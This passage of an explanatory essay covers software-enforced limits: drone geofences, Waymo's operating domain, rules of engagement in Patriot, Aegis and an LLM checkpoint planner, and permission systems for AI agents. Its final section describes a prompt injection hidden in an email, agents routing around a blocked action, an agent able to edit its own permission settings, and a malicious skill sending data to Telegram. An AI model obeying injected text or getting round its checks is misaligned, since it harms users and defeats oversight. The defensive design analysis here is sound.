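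A false signal is worse because the software may have no reason to start a fallback. In spoofing, an attacker broadcasts imitation satellite signals that shift the computed position. The polygon test still works correctly, but it uses the false position, so the drone can be over a runway while its log places it over a field. Comparing that position with a second, independent source can reveal a disagreement, but two sources alone don't show which one is wrong.

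None of the usual fallbacks is safe everywhere:

| Fallback | What it depends on | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A good position estimate and enough battery | The drone drifts downwind without a position, blocks a helicopter's path, or falls when the battery runs out |
| Land | Clear ground below | The drone comes down on a road, a crowd or water |
| Return | A good position estimate, the right home point and a clear path | The drone hits a building, crosses a stay-out region, or follows a false signal the wrong way |
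| Cut power | Nothing vulnerable below or just ahead | The falling drone injures someone |

Designers can reduce these risks by making the fallback depend on where the vehicle is, for example by having a drone finish crossing a highway before it lands. This also requires a position estimate, so a drone that has lost its position may have to choose a fallback with little information about whether it is safe to land.

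### NASA's separate fence

On many commercial drones, the fence runs on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot, so a software failure that sends the drone off course can also disable the fence. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia developed Safeguard, a separate unit that monitors the drone independently of its autopilot.

Safeguard adds two lines in front of each hard boundary. The terminate line lies as far from the boundary as the drone could still travel after an emergency shutdown. The warning line lies farther back, at a multiple of that distance that the operator can adjust. Both lines move away from the boundary as the drone speeds up. Crossing the warning line sends a signal to the autopilot, which can still turn the drone around. Crossing the terminate line triggers a shutdown that does not depend on the autopilot, such as releasing a parachute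 or cutting power to the motors.

In one series of flights, the engineers repeatedly flew a drone across a boundary without connecting Safeguard to its controls. Young and colleagues report no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, an eight-rotor drone flew along a street at 8 m/s, following a plan that deliberately led into a stay-out region above an intersection. Safeguard's warning made the drone stop and back away. The drone then retried the same plan, and Safeguard turned it back twice more, at lower speeds. A fence can block a move without supplying a better plan, so an autopilot may keep retrying until the battery runs out.

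The engineers then simulated a failed autopilot that ignored the warning. When the drone reached the terminate line, Safeguard ordered a landing, and the drone stayed out of the forbidden region. Many of the flights used a landing instead of a real shutdown to avoid wrecking the aircraft, so they are better evidence of when Safeguard triggers than of how far a drone would travel as it fell. Young and colleagues were still refining their estimate of that distance, which depends on the wind and on how each type of aircraft moves.

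The team supplemented GPS positioning with Locata, a network of small ground transmitters. Locata can work where GPS fails, but only where someone has installed the transmitters. The paper discusses jamming and weak or reflected signals, but not spoofing.

### What NASA proved

NASA researchers also checked the mathematics of geofencing with PVS, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Much of this work is in PolyCARP, an open-source library that tests whether a point is inside a polygon, predicts whether a path will enter one, and computes maneuvers to avoid it. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle (2017) explain in *The MINERVA Software Development Process* that the team proved properties of the algorithms and then compared the working code with the verified model on selected test cases. The code could still differ from the model in untested cases.

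Rounding is one cause of such differences, because a computer stores only a limited number of digits. Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, in *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, give the example of a polygon with an edge from (1, 1) to (3, 2). For a point almost exactly on that edge, ordinary computer arithmetic gives "inside" when the exact answer is "outside". Rounding can also make the count for a single edge wrong when the point is far away. The researchers suspected that errors on other edges cancel this one out, but knew of no proof.

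Moscato and colleagues solved the problem by having the program return a warning instead of an answer when rounding error could make the answer wrong. The original algorithm repeatedly tests whether some number x is at least zero. The new version tests whether x is at least e or below −e, where e is a proven upper limit on the rounding error, and returns the warning if x falls between the two. They proved that whenever their C code returns an answer, it matches the answer from exact arithmetic. For coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000, e is less than four trillionths. In meters, that is about a trillion times smaller than a typical satellite positioning error, but an error that small can still change an answer from outside to inside.

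The proof covers a polygon whose edges don't cross, and it takes the coordinates as given. It also assumes that the exact algorithm gives zero for every outside point and for no inside point. The team had shown only that the algorithm agrees with another one for the same task. A direct proof might have required them to formalize the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve without crossings divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Mathematicians proved that theorem more than a century ago, so this assumption matters much less in practice than the one about coordinates. The coordinates can be wrong even when the receiver works, since a straight edge on a flat map is generally not straight on the curved earth. Neeley and Narkawicz (2017), in *Map Projection Induced Variations in Locations of Polygon Geofence Edges*, studied how far the choice of map projection moves a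 fence.

ICAROUS, a larger NASA system, also chooses what the drone should do next. In *ICAROUS*, Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues describe a verified detector that predicts a violation and a verified resolver that computes ranges of safe maneuvers. An optimizer, which may be too complex to verify, then picks the maneuver that best suits the mission. A final verified check confirms that this maneuver meets the safety criteria. If the optimizer fails to produce one that does, the drone can use a plain maneuver from the resolver. The optimizer thus has bounded discretion, and the safety argument doesn't depend on how well it chooses. Other runtime monitors, which check each action a system proposes, divide the work similarly.

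The guarantees hold within a simplified model, in which the fence calculations treat the drone as a point moving in a straight line and assume that arithmetic errors stay within a bound. The 2016 version also assumed a mission area free of unexpected trees, birds and people, which is reasonable along a remote power line but unrealistic in a town. Consiglio and colleagues proposed pairing ICAROUS with Safeguard, which would warn ICAROUS when the drone neared a boundary and end the flight if the drone did not respond.

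### Who may override a fence

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, introduced its geofencing system in 2013 to keep pilots from straying into places such as airports and prisons. On January 13, 2025, it began replacing its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with "enhanced warning zones" based on Federal Aviation Administration data. The app still warns pilots near airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires but no longer stops the flight, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

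DJI (2025) defended the change on the principle that the operator bears final responsibility. The company had built the geofence voluntarily when drone rules were sparse. Since then, regulators have published official maps and introduced Remote ID, a signal that helps authorities identify a drone in flight. DJI had already made the same change in Britain and several European Union countries from January 2024. Pilots in the US still need FAA authorization to fly in the warning zones. In the notation for permitted actions, DJI enlarged the drone's capability, C(s), without changing its authority, A(s).

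The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) notes that pilots can bypass the warning, and cites an unauthorized DJI drone that had just hit a firefighting aircraft in Los Angeles. The collision happened on January 9, before the change took effect, so removing the fence did not cause it. If anything, it shows that DJI's enforced zones did not stop every dangerous flight.

DJI did not decide who could lawfully fly near an airport, and a locked zone could hold up an inspector or rescue team that already had permission. This is a good argument against leaving the override with the manufacturer, but giving it to the operator lets the person the fence is meant to restrain turn it off. An enforced fence helps most with careless pilots and does little against someone who builds or modifies a drone to get around it. The police can catch some careless pilots afterward. During the 2026 World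 Cup, US authorities seized drones and arrested pilots near events. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes a Texas man who faced charges after trying to film a church in Houston, which a locked zone might have prevented.

Whoever can lawfully approve the flight should control the override. An aviation authority could issue a digital permit that opens one zone to one drone for one hour, and the drone could log the permit's use. Pilots would still need a way to cross a geofence in an emergency, such as to avoid a helicopter. The case for enforcement is stronger for a drone that replans without a pilot watching, because an on-screen warning has no effect unless somebody reads it.

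The authority also has to decide who may draw the boundary. In 2026 the FAA proposed letting critical facilities obtain restrictions on drone flights, generally from the ground up to 400 feet. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) describes each restriction as a "virtual no trespassing sign" that must stay within the facility's property lines. The restriction therefore can't include a stopping margin beyond the property, so the drone in the earlier example would have to start its fallback 35 m outside the property, over a neighbor's land.

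### The domain of a self-driving car

A map alone cannot show where a self-driving car is safe, because a street that is easy to drive in dry weather may be impassable in a flood. Engineers define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend the system to work. It covers places, road types, speeds, weather and often time of day. A storm can put a car outside its domain even while it is parked inside its geofence.

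A car with a human driver in reserve can hand over control at the edge of its domain. A robotaxi may reach that edge in the middle of a trip, and it then has to stop safely or get remote help.

On April 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that the car detected potentially untraversable water and continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt. The fault was in how the car responded to what it detected. On faster roads, according to the recall papers quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane.

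Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While its engineers worked on a permanent software fix, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to The Next Web (2026). These restrictions kept cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. In effect, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain because it could not yet trust their behavior at the limits of that domain.

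Regulators can also shrink a vehicle's domain. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and that another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all five areas that had it, including Phoenix and Miami, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. A freeway ban is easy to enforce with a stored map. But a closure that a road crew set up an hour ago may not be on any map, so the car has to recognize the cones and signs, which the three cars on Highway 101 failed to do.

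A week later, on November 18, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it did not pause the service until around 11 a.m. By then one car was blocking traffic at the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Stopping is safer for a passenger than driving into deep water, as the car in San Antonio had done, but a car stopped in an intersection can delay an ambulance.

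Waymo paused its Bay Area service again from 4 a.m. on November 23, this time in advance of a forecast storm and unusually high tides. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company cited the forecasts and official safety advisories. An early pause provides a safety margin like a drone's stopping margin, but measured in hours instead of meters. It allows for errors in the forecast and for the time a fleet needs to finish its trips and get off the streets.

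## Rules of engagement written as software

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military authority stating when and how its units may use force. Soldiers learn them from pocket cards, lectures and practice scenarios, and can often ask a lawyer about a doubtful case. For a machine to follow them, someone must either turn them into conditions it can compute or give the text to a language model, and engineers have tried both.

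### What the rules contain

American forces follow the Standing Rules of Engagement, which, according to the Navy training manual *Master At Arms*, give guidance on applying force to accomplish a mission. Under the same rules, unit commanders always have the right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act (an attack) or hostile intent (a threat of imminent force). Higher commanders add rules for each operation, such as who must approve a strike on a bridge. These additions are often stricter than the law of war. In Afghanistan, for example, a British rule kept the first version of the Brimstone missile from choosing its own targets.

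| Element | What a machine can measure | What calls for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether a valid approval has arrived and is still in date | Whether it was meant for a situation like this one |
| Hostile act | Whether an object has launched a missile or opened fire | Whether that was an attack, an accident or a warning shot |
| Hostile intent | Speed, course, range, radar mode, replies to warnings | Whether this behavior means that an attack is imminent |
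| Self-defense | Time until impact | Whether force is necessary, and how much |
| Identification | Transponder replies, radar and heat signatures | Whether a person is fighting, fleeing or surrendering |
| Civilian harm | How many people are within the blast radius | Whether the expected harm is excessive |

In rules of engagement, measurements are only evidence for judgments such as hostile intent. A foreign strike aircraft might come within missile range of a destroyer and switch its radar from sweeping the sky to tracking the ship. A navy may treat this as hostile intent because pilots do it just before they launch, but they also do it to intimidate. Software can detect the switch reliably, but a programmer who writes "radar lock within 60 miles counts as hostile intent" has decided in advance that every such pilot means to attack.

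### One rule turned into a test

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, wrote a set of rules for robots guarding a military checkpoint. One rule is: "If noncombatant presence is suspected, limit actions to observation and reporting." Their system gives this sentence to a language model as it stands. A conventional program would need a predicate, a test that comes out true or false in each situation s. For example:

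N(s) is true if, in the last T seconds, a sensor has reported a noncombatant within r meters of the planned action with a score of at least θ.

When N(s) is true, the permitted set A(s) contains only observing and reporting. The English rule does not specify T, r or θ, so the programmer has to choose them.

Writing a rule of engagement as software starts with choosing a sensor. A thermal camera detects warm bodies, but "noncombatant" is a legal status that depends on what people are doing and which side they belong to. A programmer might substitute "person with no visible weapon", but that test would deny protection to a farmer who carries a rifle against thieves and give it to an unarmed scout who is directing mortar fire.

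The threshold and the time window interact. Suppose the detector looks once a second, catches a visible civilian in 90% of looks, and raises a false alarm in 2% of looks at an empty field. If a single hit within 30 seconds counts as suspicion, an empty field will trigger the rule 45% of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰), and the robots will spend much of their time responding to false alarms. Requiring three hits in a row cuts that to about 0.02%, but the rule will then miss a child who is visible for only three seconds before going behind a wall about 27% of the time, compared with 0.1% under the single-hit rule. These figures are invented, and they treat each look as independent, which is optimistic because a bush that resembles a person in one frame usually resembles one in the next. Still, some trade-off between false alarms and missed civilians is unavoidable, and it determines how much risk civilians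 bear so that the robots can work.

The program also needs a default for when the sensor data are unclear. If fog covers the lens, the detector reports nobody, and a carelessly written predicate is false, which frees the robots to act. By contrast, Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. A safer predicate would therefore also be true whenever the sensors have lacked a clear view of the area within the last T seconds.

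Even then, the predicate covers fewer cases than the rule. A guard might suspect that civilians are in a house because laundry is on the line or because school has just ended. The programmer can add tests only for the clues they have thought of.

### Aegis and Patriot

Air defense crews have worked with encoded rules since the 1980s, because a missile can arrive before people have time to discuss it. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, as automated "from detection to kill". According to NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships, radar detects an object, computers merge the reports into a single track, and operators select a weapon, all within seconds.

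Crews can automate more of this with if-then rules called doctrine statements. A simplified one might tell the system to engage any track that is inside a given sector, faster than 600 knots, below 300 feet, closing on the ship and not answering as friendly. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification, describes the function that crews use to enter doctrine manually and adjust how the ship reacts to threats. In the most automated setting, Aegis fires at any track that meets the conditions unless someone stops it. A crew can also require permission for every shot, or turn a key that disables the launchers.

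The captain translates the rules of engagement into numbers for a particular sea and week, and can change those numbers when a ferry route or an air corridor opens. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, classes Aegis and the Army's Patriot as human-supervised autonomous weapons.

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it does not fire until an operator authorizes the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost no friendly aircraft fly that high, but many fly in the lower airspace that Patriot covers. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot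 from the late 1970s, calls its logic "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode also gave operators few opportunities to influence an engagement.

### The shootings of 2003

Late on March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began its descent.

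A transponder reply should have prevented the engagement, but the British inquiry concluded that the jet's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could not use a second, simpler identification code because nobody had loaded it. The battery's main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had little information about the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

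The crew obeyed the rules of engagement, which entitled them to fire in self-defense at an anti-radiation missile. Both the Ministry of Defence and US Central Command, whose findings appear in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), reached that conclusion. But in practice the computer's criteria defined "anti-radiation missile", so commanders could have reviewed the written rules line by line without finding the mistake.

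Human approval did not prevent it either. Patriot was in a mode that required a person to approve each engagement, but the operator accepted the computer's identification (CNAS, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, 2021). The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

After the Tornado, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before any shot. This safeguard depended on everyone remembering how the two settings worked together. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Near the predicted intercept point, the interceptor's seeker found no missile. It found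 a US Navy F-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

These two cases made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 friendly sorties and nine engagements of real ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is only about one error per 20,500 flights, but with so few missiles to engage, two of eleven engagements were wrong. If Patriot had engaged 200 missiles, the same two mistakes would have made up about 1% of engagements. The same criteria that suited a mass missile attack on Western Europe were therefore poorly suited to Iraq.

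The board recommended more operator oversight and control. That would help only if operators had information the computer lacked and enough training to use it. The crew in the Tornado case had no such information. Hawley warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, attributes brittleness to design rather than to operators. The Tornado case supports both views, since either better criteria or a better-informed crew could have saved the jet.

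Software also spreads a bad rule further than a person can. CNAS points out that every copy of a program can make the same mistake in the same way, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Patriot's criteria describe targets, but in the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to encode the law itself. He set out the design in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and built a prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes attacks, and determines whether to suppress each attack.

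The governor stores constraints of two types. A prohibition forbids an attack under certain conditions, such as when the target is close to a cultural landmark. An obligation requires one, as when the mission orders call for attacking a certain kind of target in a certain area. Each constraint has a logical form that a program can evaluate, a plain-language description, and a label showing whether it comes from the law of war or from the ROE. The order of evaluation is roughly this:

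1. Check that people have authorized lethal force, that military necessity exists, and that a person has accepted responsibility. If not, hold fire.
2. Check that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. Test the prohibitions. If any applies, suppress the attack.
4. Test the obligations. If none applies, suppress the attack as well.
5. Search the available weapons, aim points and release positions for an option that is likely to destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians. If there is none, hold fire.

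The robot may shoot only if an obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. A prohibition therefore always overrides an obligation, and the robot does not shoot in cases the rules do not mention. Deleting an obligation makes the robot more cautious, while deleting a prohibition makes it less cautious.

In one simulated demonstration, a drone finds Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral, a scene based on a 2006 gathering that American forces decided not to strike. The fighters are a valid target and the mission calls for an attack, but they are standing in a cemetery, so a prohibition applies and the governor suppresses the shot. The logic works as designed, but the simulation supplied the two hardest facts, that the people were fighters and that the ground was a cemetery, which a real drone would have had to establish from the air.

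### A planner with a written rule book

With a language model, the rules don't have to be translated into logic. Solanki and colleagues gave their planner 30 rules in ordinary English. Ten are rules of engagement. They prohibit lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, require identification before escalation, call for defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous, and prevent an operator's instructions from overriding the other rules. Ten more cover workflow, such as keeping at least one robot or drone at each gate, and ten cover what each machine can do.

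When a command arrives, a search program scores each rule by how closely its wording resembles the command and passes on the top three. The planner model receives these rules, the command and the current position of every machine, and returns a list of actions in a fixed format. The same language model, given a different prompt, serves as the judge. It checks the plan before the machines carry it out, and afterward checks whether they did.

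The researchers simulated a checkpoint with four gates and gave ten commands to each of four small open models released in 2023 and 2024. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of successful missions if each model ran each command once:

| Type of command | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unknown vehicle (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
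| Recovery after a loss (2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Several events at once (4) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Policy violation (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 9 | 2 |

The judge produced these verdicts, so each model was in effect grading its own output. On a stricter count, which required every action and every rule to be exactly right, Gemma still passed all ten missions and Llama dropped to seven. Surprisingly, the smallest model did best, and ten missions are too few to explain why. The accuracy scores do not help much, because Qwen's reported recall of 0.78 is hard to reconcile with two successes in ten.

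Only one of the ten commands deliberately broke a rule. It ordered everything to the east gate at once, which would leave the other gates unguarded. None of the commands mentioned civilians or asked for force, so the experiment supports a claim about keeping gates covered but does not test the rules on lethal force and noncombatants. It also included no runs without the judge, so it cannot show how much the judge contributed.

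The search step is a more basic weakness because it finds rules by matching words, while whether a rule applies depends on the facts. "An unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate" shares only the word "is" with the noncombatant rule. The paper's example for this event retrieves the rules on inspecting vehicles, verifying identity and restricted zones. If the vehicle were a school bus, the noncombatant rule would matter most but might never reach the planner. With only 30 rules, the designers could include all of them in every prompt. Larger models would probably also follow the rules more reliably, but would take longer. Even Gemma averaged 4.17 seconds from command to completion, which is fast enough for guarding a gate but far too slow for defending a warship under attack.

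Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) return to fixed logic in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They propose that a planner attach a deterministic clause to each paragraph of a military order. Each clause would state a condition, what it permits or forbids, and whom to notify. Software would check each act beforehand and allow it, deny it or escalate it to a named officer, much as permission systems do for AI agents. In their fictional example, a chip in a mountain rescue drone checks every maneuver against four clauses, even without a radio link. An investigator could at least trace each number to the officer who approved it, which was not true of Patriot's criteria. But the proposal has not been tested empirically, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper, so they have not shown how to write a clause for excessive harm.

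### Whether judgment can become a predicate

Many critics think nobody can write software that judges proportionality. The law of war prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, divided this test into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and angle that harm the fewest bystanders, which is what the last step of Arkin's governor does. The hard problem is to decide whether the target is worth those deaths. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on plans that only a general may know. A bridge can be vital the day before a river crossing and nearly worthless the day after. Arkin's governor compares expected harm with a value for military necessity, but a person has to choose that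 value, and this choice requires most of the judgment.

Distinction, the duty to tell fighters from civilians, is difficult for another reason. A fighter who drops a rifle and raises both hands is no longer a lawful target. Neither is one who is unconscious, or one who is trying to surrender but cannot drop a strapped-on rifle. A programmer can list these cases, but people who write ROE for soldiers rely on the soldiers to recognize unlisted cases.

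Armed forces use numerical thresholds for civilian harm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the defense secretary had to review any strike that American planners expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. A program could easily apply that threshold, but it only determined who had to judge the strike. A strike expected to kill five civilians could still be excessive, so numerical thresholds are much better suited to deciding when to refer a strike than to deciding whether its expected harm is excessive.

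People also judge badly at times. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Work blames cognitive overload among the ship's commanders and thinks better automation might have prevented the shootdown. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported it descending. That supports giving machines the questions they can measure, such as altitude, but it is little evidence either way about other questions.

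Language models weaken the objection somewhat, because they can assess a description of a case without anyone reducing "excessive" to a formula. But nobody can determine in advance which attacks such a model would permit, the way a lawyer can by reading a list of prohibitions.

### Rules that only forbid

One response is to accept the objection and try to avoid it by having people authorize attacks and using software only to forbid them. If people have permitted the set A(s) and the software forbids the set F(s), the weapon may do only what is in A(s) and outside F(s). Even a crude F(s) cannot add an attack to those people have permitted. A program that wrongly detects civilians wastes a mission, but it does not itself kill anyone. Arkin added that a robot can be more cautious than a soldier because it has no life of its own to protect.

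The argument depends on people judging as carefully with the software as they would without it. Patriot's crew had learned to trust its classifications, and an operator who trusts a filter may treat whatever passes through it as approved, in which case the software is authorizing attacks in practice. The argument is also weaker if the person gave permission hours earlier, before anyone knew what the weapon would find.

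It also assumes that refusing is safe. At the simulated checkpoint, a family might drive toward a gate where someone has just opened fire. Because the robot detects possible noncombatants, it may only observe and report. That rules out telling the driver to stop, even though other rules in the set call for warnings and let ground robots give them. A better draft would exempt warnings, but no redrafting helps when every available action could kill someone.

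In *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a fictional story by a US Navy commander, a destroyer sails near a disputed reef with Aegis set to require an operator's permission before firing. Missiles approach at three times the speed of sound, and the crew sounds the alarm less than five seconds before impact. The ship launches interceptors, but they have barely begun to climb when the missiles hit. Montgomery blames the loss of the ship on the slow reactions of the people in the loop, because Aegis had to hold fire until someone gave permission.

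The right threshold for firing depends on how many people each kind of error would kill. Let p be the chance that a track is a real attack, L the lives lost by failing to stop it, and l the lives lost by firing wrongly. Counting only expected deaths, and assuming that the interceptor works, firing is better when p exceeds l/(L + l). According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a missile that Patriot failed to stop might kill thousands of people, while a wrong launch would kill fewer than ten. With L = 1,000 and l = 10, firing is better whenever p is above about 1%, so a rule that forbade firing below 90% certainty would lose far more lives than it saved. If the missile is aimed at the battery itself and would kill four soldiers, and the jet mistaken for it carries two people, the threshold is 33%. This arithmetic is not the legal test, but it shows why no single threshold suits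 both cases.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that most proposed restrictions on such weapons are likely to put additional lives at risk. His argument is persuasive for a ship under missile attack, but much less so for a drone hunting trucks. If the drone holds fire, its target may escape and do harm later, but commanders usually have time to find it again or send something else. Forbidding autonomous attacks is a sound default when the attack can wait. For last-second defense, someone has to authorize firing in advance, using conditions that protected objects cannot meet. For example, no airliner flies just above the sea at three times the speed of sound, but a descending jet could meet the criteria used by the Patriot air-defense system.

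After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for approval. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and no more ballistic missiles came.

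## Permission systems for AI agents

A permission system allows an AI agent's tool call, refuses it or refers it to a person. These decisions are usually less urgent than a Patriot crew's, since an email can wait an hour for approval without anyone getting hurt. But an agent can make hundreds of calls in that hour, far more than a person can review with care. Designers therefore try to have the system decide most calls automatically, while still catching the dangerous ones.

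### One call, from request to result

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward every invoice to an outside address. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The model may then write a tool call that names the email tool, the outside recipient and the files to attach.

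Before running a tool call, the program around the model passes it to a policy check, which compares the tool and its arguments, and in some systems the earlier calls, with a set of rules. If the rules allow the call, the program runs it. If they forbid it, the model receives an error message instead of a result. If they require approval, the program pauses and shows the request to the user.

After a permission system refuses an action, the model can replan and continue the task. NASA's test drone kept retrying a route that its geofence had blocked, and an agent that can't email a file may try copying it to a shared folder. The permission system therefore has to cover every action that would produce the same result.

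Adding "never email outsiders" to an agent's instructions makes such an email less likely but does not block it, because the model applying the instruction is the same one that may have mistaken an attacker's text for an order. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that enforcement needs an independent control that can stop the tool call. They describe six places to put one, from a guard beside the model to the service that receives the request. A check near the model can take account of the user's task, but the agent may be able to reach a tool without passing through it. A check at the mail server is harder to avoid, but the server often receives only a valid credential, with nothing to show why the agent is sending the message. They recommend using several layers.

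*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform on which scientists use coding agents to run large computations. In its default mode, agents may read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before submitting a computation or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. Restricting writes also protects the permission system, because an agent that could edit its own settings in the home directory might remove the other limits. Users can choose a stricter mode, in which the agent only proposes changes, or an "autopilot" mode, in which it never asks for confirmation.

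### Least privilege

The usual standard for setting such limits is least privilege. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An administrator can work out an ordinary program's privileges once because its job stays roughly the same, but an agent's job changes with each request.

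*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) studies this problem in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to give an agent new abilities. One real skill, "deep-work", tracks the user's working sessions. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, it also directs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the computer's network settings and command history. Wu and colleagues count a sensitive action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorize it or if the task would succeed without it. They confirmed such actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or nearly 10%. Because either condition is enough, the count includes both careless design and likely malice.

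Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege into five levels. For the invoice task, they might work like this:

| Level | What it limits | Limit for the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | Reading mail, but not sending it or making payments |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the call | No more searches once the agent has found the invoices |
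| Argument | The object, recipient, path or amount | Only messages in the invoices folder |
| Data | How much of the result reaches the model | Dates and totals, without bank account numbers |
| Delegation | What a second agent may receive | A helper that adds up totals gets the numbers but no mailbox access |

A system that stops at the first level can still leave an agent with a lot of power. For example, an agent whose only tool is email can send any file it has read to anyone with an email address.

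The privileges an agent needs also depend on its plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can prepare a report by processing records on the user's own computer or by sending them to an online service. Both plans produce the same report, but the second discloses the records to another company and needs permission to do so. An agent that switches plans halfway can therefore need permissions it doesn't have, even though its goal hasn't changed. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), systems enforce privilege limits when an agent acts but don't account for them during planning, so agents often choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

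### A brief that leaves its scope open

Instructions to AI agents often leave as much undecided as the checkpoint rule on noncombatants did. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the example of a security firm whose agent tests a client's websites for weaknesses. The client's letter begins "Test all subdomains of *.example.com". It allows only GET and HEAD requests, which normally read from a website without changing it. It also forbids using local files or starting programs, caps requests at 10,000, and limits reports to the operator's dashboard.

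That is more precise than most instructions to an agent, but the letter leaves basic questions open. A subdomain may run on the computers of a hosting company that never agreed to a test, and another may lead into the client's private network. A page in scope may also redirect the agent to a different domain.

David and colleagues replace the letter with a contract that software can check. The contract tests each action against the history so far. The target must be in scope, the kind of action must be on the allowed list and not on the forbidden list, the budget must not be exhausted, and any declared disclosure must go to an approved recipient. Their example runs roughly as follows:

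| Request | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a page on api.example.com | Allowed | The target and method are both permitted |
| Read a second page there, which redirects to admin.example-corp.com | Allowed | The address requested is in scope |
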